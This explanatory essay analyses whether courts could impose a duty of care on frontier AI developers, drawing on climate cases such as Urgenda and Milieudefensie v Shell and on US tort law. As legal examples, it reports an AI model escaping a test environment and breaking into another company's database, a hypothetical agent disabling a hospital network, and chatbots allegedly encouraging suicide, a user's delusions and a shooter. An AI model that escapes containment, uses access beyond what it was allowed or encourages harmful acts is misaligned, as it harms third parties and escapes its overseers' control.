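# Could courts impose a duty of care on frontier AI developers?

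## What a duty of care is and what climate plaintiffs did with it

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take care not to harm other people. Motorists owe one to pedestrians, and doctors to their patients. Since about 2015, a growing number of plaintiffs have asked courts to hold that governments and large emitters of greenhouse gases owe such a duty to people harmed by climate change. In the two best-known cases, both Dutch, the Urgenda foundation sued the state and campaigners sued the oil company Shell.

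Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face similar demands. In November 2026 several nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced models. Whether the climate plaintiffs' methods can work against these companies depends on the structure of a civil claim, because a plaintiff must prove every part of it to win.

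### How a civil claim works

People who sue over an injury usually rely on tort law, the rules about harms that one party wrongfully causes another. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures built much of it, case by case. The most common tort is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury.

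A textbook chapter, *Negligence Torts*, gives the example of a house painter whose bucket of paint lands on a customer's car. The painter owes the customer a duty of care, and he breaches it if he handles the bucket less carefully than a reasonable professional would. The ruined paintwork is the damage. If the bucket had landed on the painter's own car, he would have been just as careless, but the customer would have had no claim.

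To prove causation, the customer must show two things. The first is but-for causation, which means that the car would not have been damaged if the painter had taken care. The second is proximate cause, a connection direct enough that it is fair to hold the painter responsible. This usually means that the painter could reasonably have anticipated that sort of harm. If the customer proves all this, the court awards a remedy, in this case compensatory damages, which is money meant to put him back where he was before the accident.

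Lawyers split the duty element into whether a duty exists and how much care it demands, which is called the standard of care. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, an outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, tells students to assume a duty exists unless a special rule says otherwise. The standard of care is by default the care a reasonable and prudent person would take in the circumstances. For AI developers, whether a duty exists looks like the easier question. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law already obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to injure the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, or to damage those people's property. That rule applies to a company that trains AI models without any new statute. What reasonable care means for such a company is much less clear, since courts have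 decided very little about general-purpose models.

Negligence is one of several claims a plaintiff can bring, and many plaintiffs plead more than one. A defendant is liable in negligence for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the plaintiff has to identify something the defendant should have done differently, such as a test it skipped or a safeguard it left out.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add new ones.

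Product liability lets a person recover from the commercial seller of a defective product without proving that the seller was careless. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan finds that no US state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

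Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. A public official typically sues on behalf of everyone in a state or city. Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023) traces these suits to the English Crown's suits over blocked roads and waterways.

In a human-rights claim against a state, by contrast, the claimant argues that the state failed in a positive obligation, which is a duty to take steps to protect people, including from private companies. European climate claimants have relied mainly on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI equivalent would be a suit against a government that had left dangerous development unregulated. Such a suit would affect developers only indirectly, through whatever rules the government then had to adopt.

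### Paying for harm and preventing it

A developer's duty of care raises two questions that are easily confused: whether the developer must pay after it has injured someone, and whether a court can order it to adopt safety measures before anyone is hurt. A court could readily hold the developer liable for an injury yet refuse to order safety measures in advance.

In England, courts of law once awarded money, while separate courts of equity issued injunctions (orders to do something or to stop doing it) and orders to abate a nuisance, according to the *History of Public Nuisance* from the IADC, an association of defence lawyers. Public nuisance suits have been used to seek both kinds of remedy. A century ago, American officials used them to stop sewage discharges into rivers. In the 1990s, states used public nuisance as the framework for suits that ended with the tobacco industry agreeing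 to pay $246 billion. Kendrick notes that these claims do better in settlement talks than at trial. In Oklahoma, for example, a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay the state $465 million over opioids, but the state's supreme court overturned the judgment.

Nearly all the injury suits that Ramakrishnan collects against AI developers concern harm that has already happened. In one, the plaintiffs allege that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself; in another, that a chatbot reinforced a man's delusions until he killed his mother. Such suits can also make future products safer, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But that incentive is weaker for the most serious harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that damages cannot properly deter a harm so large that compensation would exceed the company's assets, and that a final judgment can take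 years or even decades. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of liability may have the perverse effect of discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they are in a position to find. Both works treat these weaknesses as reasons for legislatures and agencies to regulate, and neither proposes that judges address them through injunctions.

A plaintiff who wants an injunction before any wrong has occurred must persuade the court that a wrong is coming. English lawyers call this a precautionary injunction. Capper (2025), in *"Newcomer" Injunctions*, finds no formula for granting one; in the main cases, judges looked at how likely the wrong was and how much damage it would probably do. Training slides from Landmark Chambers, a set of barristers, set out a two-stage test. First, there must be a strong probability that the defendant will breach the claimant's rights unless the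 court grants an injunction. Second, the harm must be so grave and irreparable that even an injunction granted at the moment of the breach would leave the claimant without an adequate remedy.

American federal courts are at least as strict about preliminary injunctions, which keep things as they are until trial. The law firm Bona Law explains the test through *Winter*, in which environmental plaintiffs tried to stop the US Navy from using sonar that could harm marine mammals. The Supreme Court required them to show that irreparable harm was likely. The evidence must also point to a real and immediate threat. A plaintiff who can show only that something terrible might happen is likely to fail under either country's rules.

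### Why climate cases are the model

Climate plaintiffs took on the harder question with a problem that fits tort law badly. Millions of sources emit greenhouse gases, and no single one causes a given flood or heatwave. The harm falls on people all over the world, most of whom have never dealt with the companies they blame, and legislatures have been slow to act. Much of this applies to AI. Several developers release models of comparable ability, the victims of a serious failure could be strangers on another continent, and Ramakrishnan describes the advance regulation of these models as "anemic". If courts have found ways around these difficulties in emissions cases, a plaintiff worried about AI will want to use them.

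*Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986. Most have little bearing on AI developers, but what the report calls framework cases are the closest parallel. A government framework case challenges the ambition or execution of a state's climate policy as a whole. Plaintiffs filed at least 163 of these between 2015 and 2025, including *Neubauer* in Germany and *KlimaSeniorinnen* against Switzerland. *Urgenda* is also a government framework case. A corporate framework case asks a court to make a company change its policies across the whole group. There are at least 25 of these, including the Shell case and one against the Italian energy company ENI. In both kinds, the claimants seek lower future emissions rather than money.

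In another line of cases, people or local governments seek damages from large emitters, mainly for their past contribution to global warming. Setzer and Higham call these systemic polluter pays cases and count at least 43. Examples include a Peruvian farmer's suit against the German utility RWE and Boulder County's suit against the oil company Suncor. Some claimants seek both damages and emissions cuts, as a group of Indonesian islanders does in a case against the cement maker Holcim.

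Climate plaintiffs have had limited success so far. Of the 49 government framework cases that Setzer and Higham found had reached a country's highest court, 18 ended well for climate action and 31 did not. Against companies, half of the 30 polluter pays and corporate framework cases with a significant preliminary ruling since 2020 got past that stage. None had won on both the law and the facts when the survey came out in June 2026, shortly before a court ruled in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies on 25 June. This record is decent evidence that judges will hear such claims against a company, but weak evidence that they will grant what the claimants ask for.

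*Corporate defences in climate litigation* (2026), a study from the London School of Economics, sorts companies' defences into six strategies. Companies argue that responsibility is too diffuse to assign to them, that they owe no legal duty, that the science is uncertain, that the plaintiffs' scientific evidence lacks credibility, and that courts are not competent to decide such matters. They also make the substitution argument, that if the defendant stopped, others would supply the same product and the harm would occur anyway. A frontier AI developer could use all six with few changes. The substitution argument would be especially easy to make for a company whose rivals were about to release similar models.

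### Two test cases

Neither of the following cases is real. They mark out the easy and the hard end of the problem.

In Case A, a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The agent leaves the test environment and disables a hospital's network. The agent can be traced to the developer through the logs, and the hospital sues for compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that existing tort law would make a developer liable in a similar example, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm. The worm gets out through a flaw in the developer's containment measures, spreads to millions of machines and damages property.

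Och, a practising lawyer, expects in *Negligence & AI* that causation will be perhaps the most difficult element for plaintiffs in AI cases, because model behaviour is opaque, versions change, and several people may act between a system's output and the injury. Audit trails and version records can settle such disputes, and Case A is designed so that they do. The parties would still dispute breach, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have contained the agent better, and they might also dispute what kind of loss counts. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, so a patient physically injured because a machine stopped working has a stronger claim than a hospital that lost a week's revenue.

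In Case B, nothing has gone wrong yet. A developer is about to release a new model, and residents ask a court to order safeguards first. They say the release would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 0.10% to 0.14%. These figures are invented for illustration.

The two sides' lawyers would describe the same numbers differently, and both would be right. The residents' lawyer would say that the model increases the annual risk of an attack by 40%. The developer's lawyer would say that it adds 0.04 percentage points, or four chances in 10,000 each year, and that even with the model on the market an attack is very unlikely in any given year. Over ten years at constant risk, the chance of at least one attack is about 1.4% with the model and 1.0% without it.

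The residents' strongest argument is the size of the possible harm. If an attack killed 10,000 people, the added risk would amount to four expected deaths a year, and few regulators would allow a factory to impose that risk. But the English test first requires a strong probability that the defendant will breach the claimants' rights. If the residents can show no breach other than the attack itself, 0.14% a year is so far below that threshold that the court might never consider how many people would die.

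## How courts derived duties for states and oil companies

The climate rulings rest on legal texts that don't mention emissions. Judges applied treaty articles on the rights to life and private life and, in the Shell case, a general clause in the Dutch Civil Code about careful conduct. To order a specific reduction, they relied on what scientists and governments had already agreed. A claimant seeking a similar order against an AI developer would need a substitute for that agreement.

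### Urgenda and the 25% order

Urgenda and about 900 co-plaintiffs sued the Dutch state because it planned to cut emissions too slowly. A district court ruled for them in 2015, as did an appeal court in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order requiring the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

Before the Supreme Court ruled, the state had accepted that climate change endangered people in the Netherlands, that emissions had to fall urgently, and that it had to contribute. It denied only that human-rights law compelled it to act and that the law required a 25% cut in emissions.

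The court started from Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state that knows of a real and immediate risk to people must take suitable steps against it. The Dutch judges read "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, however long it takes to materialise. They cited an earlier European Court case about pollution that might appear only in 20 to 50 years. Urgenda did not have to name the future victims, because in environmental cases these articles protect the whole population of an area. The state also had to act even if the danger was uncertain, as long as there was a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of it.

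The state also argued that the problem was too global for these articles to cover, and that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The judges answered that the Netherlands had to do "its part". They based this on the UN climate convention, in which every country accepts responsibility for its own contribution, and on the principle that states must not harm one another. They quoted a UN commentary under which, when several states pollute the same river, each is responsible for its own discharge. If one state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, they reasoned, all of them could. They added that every tonne avoided helps, because the world has a limited carbon budget, the amount it can still emit before warming passes a given level.

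The judges said that politicians should normally decide how large a country's share should be, and that courts may set only a minimum. If scientists and governments agree clearly enough on the least that a country must do, a court may treat that as the country's minimum fair share, even when the agreement is not legally binding. The judges reserved this power for "clear-cut cases".

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published a scenario for keeping warming to 2°C in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25–40% between 1990 and 2020. Governments repeated that range at successive climate conferences, and the European Union said that a 30% cut was necessary. The Dutch state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court saw no reason why the Netherlands, a rich country with very high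 emissions per person, should do less than the group.

The state's own record also counted against it. Until 2011, Dutch policy had aimed for a 30% cut by 2020. The government then fell back on an EU-wide target of 20% and never gave a scientific reason. When the appeal judges asked what cut by 2020 the state's plans for 2030 and 2050 implied, the answer was 28%. The Supreme Court therefore expected the state to explain how a 20% cut could be responsible, which it was unable to do.

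The order required only the bottom of the range and let the state choose its own measures. This freedom mattered legally because Dutch courts may order the state to reach a goal but may not order parliament to pass a law with particular content.

The state narrowly met the goal. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022), emissions were 25.5% below the 1990 level, about one megatonne under the ceiling. The agency's first estimate, recorded in its *Urgenda target* (2022), was 24.5%, which would have missed the goal. Traffic emitted 4.5 megatonnes less than in 2019, largely because people stayed at home during the pandemic, and warm weather cut heating emissions by about 1.5 megatonnes. Either effect was larger than the one-megatonne margin. In NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists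 say*, Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said the result was a coincidence and "not because of policy." Lower coal use cut emissions by nearly 9 megatonnes in one year, more than both effects combined, but it is hard to say how much of that the court order caused.

The target also applies to later years. Revised figures in Statistics Netherlands' *What volume of greenhouse gases do we emit?* (2024) show that the country narrowly missed it in 2021, with a 24.8% reduction, but exceeded it in 2023, with 34.0%.

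### KlimaSeniorinnen and the duty to have a plan

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights recognised a similar duty in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*. It held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective state protection from serious harm by climate change to their life, health and quality of life. The Court ruled in favour of an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, but did not allow the individual women who had joined the case to sue.

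Strasbourg judges usually leave national authorities some freedom, called a margin of appreciation, in how they protect rights. Here they gave states little freedom over whether to aim for carbon neutrality and wide freedom over how to reach it. The judges would check whether a state has a proper framework. It needs a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget, or an equivalent limit on future emissions, for the years until then. It also needs intermediate targets, evidence that the state is meeting them, and regular updates. A single gap will not necessarily put a state in breach, because the judges assess the framework as a whole.

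Swiss law required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, but average emissions over 2013–2020 were only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a revised law in a 2021 referendum. Parliament then passed a stopgap that ran until 2024 and a longer-term act whose targets started in 2031, so neither covered 2025–2030. The government had never calculated a national carbon budget and argued that no established method existed. The Court was not persuaded that a framework could work without a budget, and found a violation.

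The Dutch judges had derived a figure for emissions cuts from international agreement. The Strasbourg judges declined to do so because each country has to work out its own path, and the Paris Agreement's global temperature goals cannot by themselves show whether one country has complied. They instead faulted Switzerland for never calculating its own emissions limits. Judges have less to decide when they enforce this duty to quantify than when they choose the number themselves.

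A Dutch court imposed a similar duty early in 2026, when Greenpeace won a case over climate protection for Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court gave the state 18 months to set absolute emissions targets for the whole economy. On 24 November the appeal court refused to suspend most of that order while the state appeals, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026). The appeal court exempted aviation and shipping, for which Greenpeace had made no claim.

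### What states owe one another

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked what international law requires of states and what the legal consequences are when they cause significant harm. The opinion was unanimous, one of only five such advisory opinions in nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

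The opinion rests largely on due diligence, a duty to make serious efforts to prevent harm, which a state can meet even if harm occurs. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, summarises the duty as requiring states to do their utmost to mitigate climate change, under both treaties and custom. Customary rules bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them as law. One such rule obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the judges held that it applies even though the conduct behind climate change is "diffuse and multifaceted". Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025) quotes the judges as calling the standard "stringent".

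The judges also said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate a private firm with due diligence, even though the firm's emissions are not the state's own conduct, as the law firm Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains.

This last point would carry over to AI fairly easily. If a developer's model harmed people abroad, their government could argue that the developer's home state had failed to regulate a danger it knew about. This argument wouldn't require an AI treaty, since the ICJ held in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Bringing such a case would be harder. Only states can sue at the ICJ, its advisory opinions are not binding, and neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, accepts its compulsory jurisdiction.

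### Milieudefensie v Shell

Human-rights treaties bind states rather than companies, so Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, based its case against Shell on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code. That article requires people who act unlawfully to compensate for the damage they cause. Conduct that no statute forbids can still be unlawful if it breaches unwritten standards of how people ought to behave towards one another.

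Judges have to decide what those standards require. In its 2021 Shell ruling, the district court in The Hague relied partly on the rights to life and private life, and partly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text under which companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. The judges used the European Convention on Human Rights as evidence of which interests a careful company must not endanger, but did not apply it to Shell directly.

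The court then ordered Shell to cut the group's net CO2 emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the order covered Scope 3, the emissions from Shell's value chain, chiefly from customers burning its fuel. Shell had to make a serious effort to cut these emissions but did not have to guarantee the result. The court based the 45% figure on global pathways for keeping warming to 1.5°C.

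Shell appealed and moved its headquarters to London. Ben van Beurden, its chief executive at the time, later called the ruling "a massive contributing factor" in the move, though not the only reason (Ramsay 2026, *A legal catastrophe*).

In November 2024 the appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty of care, but it threw out the order to cut emissions and refused to set any cut in its place. It accepted that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, that this right informs the standard of care, and that companies like Shell therefore have a responsibility to reduce their emissions. It also suggested that investing in new oil and gas fields might breach that duty.

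Shell had already announced a cut in emissions from its own operations about as deep as the one Milieudefensie wanted, so the judges saw no breach to prevent. For Scope 3 emissions, they found no scientific consensus on a percentage cut for a company like Shell. *The Shell appeal ruling*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that a 45% cut for the world does not mean a 45% cut for each company, because pathways differ between sectors and countries. For example, a company that sells gas to customers who are giving up coal can raise its own Scope 3 emissions while global emissions fall. The judges also accepted that other suppliers would step in if Shell sold less.

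The step that failed here, applying a group's figure to one of its members, had worked in *Urgenda*. But governments had negotiated countries' shares for decades, which nobody had done for oil companies, and the Dutch state had once adopted the range as its own policy.

Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the outcome as the rejection of all Milieudefensie's claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) says that Shell already has a duty to reduce its emissions. Both are right, because the court recognised the duty in its reasons but issued no order to enforce it.

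Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal judges had used two different tests. He said they weighed everything relevant, including human rights, the seriousness of the danger and Shell's power to act, when deciding whether Shell had a duty, but looked only for scientific consensus on a percentage when deciding what the duty required. Cox called the existence of a duty and its content "two sides of the same normative coin" and asked the court to apply the broad test to both. According to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), Shell replied that capping a company's emissions is a job for legislators, not judges.

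Cox has a good point about consistency, because courts routinely decide what care requires without waiting for scientists to agree. In a medical negligence case, for example, a judge hears conflicting experts and chooses between them. The appeal judges' caution is easier to defend for this remedy, since a court that sets a percentage for a global company's whole business should be able to explain how it chose the number.

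The Supreme Court can review only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately, so neither side can bring new evidence. Its advocate general gives it an independent opinion before it rules. In July, Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) said the opinion was expected at the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027. Chambers says the opinion could come as late as March 2027 and the judgment as late as September 2027.

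Milieudefensie filed a second case against Shell in April 2026. It still wants emissions cuts, now in steps between 2030 and 2050, but it also asks the court to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields. Loyens & Loeff read this as a response to the appeal ruling. The claims exclude carbon credits and restrict sales of polluting assets to competitors. Such sales would lower Shell's emissions figures but leave global emissions unchanged. The claims also focus on investment decisions, which Shell controls, and depend less on a contested percentage for emissions cuts.

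Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions. Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* that a Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas. A month earlier, in climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the judges of Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not accept that they had a role to play. Chambers calls the German rulings the first final judgments by a top European civil court on whether companies owe a duty to cut emissions. A developer sued in Europe would cite them.

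### What could replace the temperature target

If the residents in Case B sued their own government in Europe, arguing that it must require safeguards before developers release models like this one, they would have to prove several things that the Dutch state admitted in *Urgenda*.

Claimants could cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 to show that governments know of the danger. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, together with the European Union, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. But the signatories did not say how likely such harm was, or how much each country had to do about it.

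The closest AI equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and advised by experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. A judge could rely on it for what current models can do and which risks researchers take seriously. However, its first full edition, from January 2025, recorded sharp disagreement among experts over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Neither the IPCC nor the AI report makes policy recommendations, but the IPCC's 2007 report included a range of emissions cuts for developed countries that a judge could apply, and the AI report has no equivalent.

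Treaty law offers a little more. In 2024 the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg court's parent organisation, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature. States that join must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and must consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. Residents might be able to rely on the convention even against a government that has not ratified it, because Strasbourg judges look for common ground in international instruments when they interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands quoted their statement that the state concerned need not have ratified all of those instruments. But the AI convention is vague. It gives states considerable choice over how they deal with private companies, and it exempts national security activities.

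A carbon budget would be even harder to replace. It works because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so a judge can be sure that each tonne avoided reduces warming. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But danger does not rise in proportion to computing power. Better methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older large one, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they will help a user do. A limit on computing power might be sensible policy, but a court could not use it to work out how much risk a given developer had added.

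Governments have not agreed on a ceiling for the risk from AI, though safety regulators have long used such ceilings elsewhere. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds about 1 in 5,000 a year. The added risk in Case B is 4 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,500, which is twice that limit. This comparison would help a claimant, because it shows that the added risk is not small by the standards of dangerous industry. Still, one country's rule for industrial plants is far from an international consensus, and engineers can estimate the failure rate of a chemical plant much better than anyone can estimate the figures in Case B.

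Developers' own public statements could also matter in court. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Dutch state's old 30% target badly weakened its defence in *Urgenda*, and a developer that quietly dropped a commitment of this kind could weaken its own defence in the same way. But Shell's announced cuts to its own emissions protected it, because they left the court with no breach to prevent. A developer that publishes safety rules and follows them could make the same argument, even if the rules are weak.

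These materials are probably enough for a European court to find that a state must act on severe AI risks, and perhaps for a Dutch court to find that a developer owes a general duty under Article 6:162. The leading developers are not Dutch, so that court would first have to establish that it had jurisdiction. These materials are not enough for a court to set a specific figure that a state or developer must meet. If the Dutch Supreme Court holds that judges need scientific consensus before they can say what a company's duty requires, AI claimants could end up where Milieudefensie is now, with a court recognising the duty but refusing to issue an order. If it accepts Cox's argument, their position improves a great deal.

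Either way, claimants would do better to copy the second Shell case than the first. In Case B, they would ask for a specific safeguard, such as an independent test of whether the model can help someone plan an attack, and use the percentages only as evidence that the safeguard is needed.

### Dangerous activities

The European Court of Human Rights was enforcing duties to regulate hazards long before it heard a climate case. In April 1993, a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. Nine of the dead were relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, and in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) the Court held that the state had violated the right to life.

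The European Court of Human Rights drew a general rule from *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a case about a fatal explosion at a rubbish tip, and has repeated it since, including in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. A state must have regulations suited to the particular activity and its level of risk. The rules have to cover every stage, from the first licence to daily running, security and inspection, and oblige everyone involved to take practical steps to protect people whose lives the activity endangers. Applied to AI models, this rule is close to what many advocates of AI regulation want. It also requires no temperature target or global carbon budget.

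In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the judges said they could not simply apply these older cases to the climate, because those cases involved an identifiable source of harm, people known to be exposed to it, and precautions that someone could take locally. Greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities, such as heating and farming, and harm people through a long chain of events, and cutting them means changing most of the economy.

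Frontier AI falls between the two but is closer to the rubbish tip on the most important points. Only a handful of companies train these models, a regulator can name them, and most precautions have to be taken inside them. Case A fits the older cases almost exactly. If a patient died because the escaped agent shut down the hospital's network, and the government had been warned about weak containment and done nothing, the family's claim against the state would look much like Öneryıldız's. The family would not have to show that the state released the agent. Stoyanova (2024) explains that positive obligations rest on the idea that people would have been better protected if the state had acted.

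Case B is less like the Istanbul case, because a stranger would have to misuse the model, the victims could be anywhere, and the warning concerns a general possibility, whereas the Turkish authorities had a report about a particular heap of rubbish. People worried about the model may have more in common with the neighbours of two Swiss nuclear power stations, who complained in Strasbourg in the 1990s that they could not get a proper court hearing. In *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997) the judges held that the neighbours had not shown a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. In *Athanassoglou* (2000) they added that the applicants were really contesting the use of nuclear energy as such, which each country should decide democratically. A government could make the same argument against residents who want to stop the release of a powerful model.

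The nuclear cases are a serious but perhaps not fatal obstacle. They concerned the right to a court hearing under Article 6 and did not settle what Articles 2 and 8 require. Switzerland also had a licensing system for nuclear plants, so the neighbours were challenging how it had used its rules. A state with no binding safety rules for frontier AI would find it harder to claim that it had made a considered choice. EU governments would point to the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The dispute would then be about whether those rules are adequate and enforced, questions on which the Strasbourg judges usually give states wide discretion.

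When a government licenses a dangerous activity, opponents can also challenge that decision in court. On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, analyses what the judgment means for the environmental assessments that such projects require. A court reviewing an approval can decide whether the government properly assessed the project's effects without deciding how much oil is too much. European governments do not approve new general-purpose models before release, so AI claimants have no comparable decision to challenge.

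### Why this route is mostly closed in the United States

These cases are of little help in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. American constitutional rights mainly restrict what the government may do to people and seldom require it to protect them from one another. In the leading case, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy severely, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the boy's constitutional rights, because the Due Process Clause does not guarantee protection from private violence.

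The main exceptions are for people in state custody and, in some lower courts, for dangers that officials created. Neither covers a government that merely fails to regulate AI companies. Some state constitutions go further than the federal one. Montana's guarantees a right to a clean and healthful environment, and in 2024 the state's supreme court relied on that right to rule for young plaintiffs in a climate case. But someone suing over AI risks would struggle to argue that a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic counts as damage to the environment. Americans who want a court to impose safety duties on a developer will therefore generally have to sue the developer rather than the government.

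## The duties AI developers already owe under tort law

An American who sues an AI developer over a physical injury can rely on the general duty of reasonable care, which already applies. This is an easier starting point than Urgenda's lawyers had, since they needed to derive the Dutch state's duty from treaty articles that never mention emissions. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American common law that many judges follow, the duty of reasonable care ordinarily arises when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including property damage. It does not depend on the victim being the developer's customer or on the developer having sold anything.

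However, judges can make exceptions to the duty of care for categories of cases, even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a builder allegedly caught Covid-19 because his employer ignored public health rules, and his wife then became seriously ill. The California Supreme Court held that the employer owed her no duty. Almost any infected worker could pass the virus on, and the judges feared the effect of so much potential liability on the community. A California developer whose model had harmed thousands of strangers would probably cite this case to argue that it owed them no duty.

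### Misuse, leaks and losses without injury

A person who commits a crime with a model's help is liable for the damage. Courts have barely begun to decide when the developer is liable too. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which a criminal's act frees the defendant from liability only if it was unforeseeable. Developers would struggle to argue that serious misuse was unforeseeable, since they have warned about it themselves.

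But foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care. Courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have a driving licence, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly. Some courts have similarly protected gun makers. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well. By contrast, Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a model without carefully checking how people could misuse it. A criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm that he could not have built without it. They think the developer could plausibly be liable.

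A federal court in Florida may soon have to draw this line. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI wants the suit dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A ruling for OpenAI on duty would weaken the position of the residents in Case B, because the attack they fear would also be carried out by a third party.

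The general duty also covers models that a developer never releases. Companies run their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own research, and this can endanger outsiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and broke into a database belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, which Ramakrishnan calls the first known incident of its kind. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite this incident and that Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so they may never produce a ruling on negligence.

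A developer can also create a risk by securing a model poorly. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Ramakrishnan would apply negligence law here too. The developer could hardly argue that the theft was unforeseeable, because security measures exist to prevent theft. It would be harder to decide how much security is reasonable against, say, a foreign intelligence service.

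Developers who publish their models' weights cannot recall them or watch how people use them, so a court would have to judge the decision to publish. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits this task because it lets the court consider the benefits of openness, such as safety research by outsiders. He also expects courts to distinguish between the developer and whoever modifies the model. If a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless.

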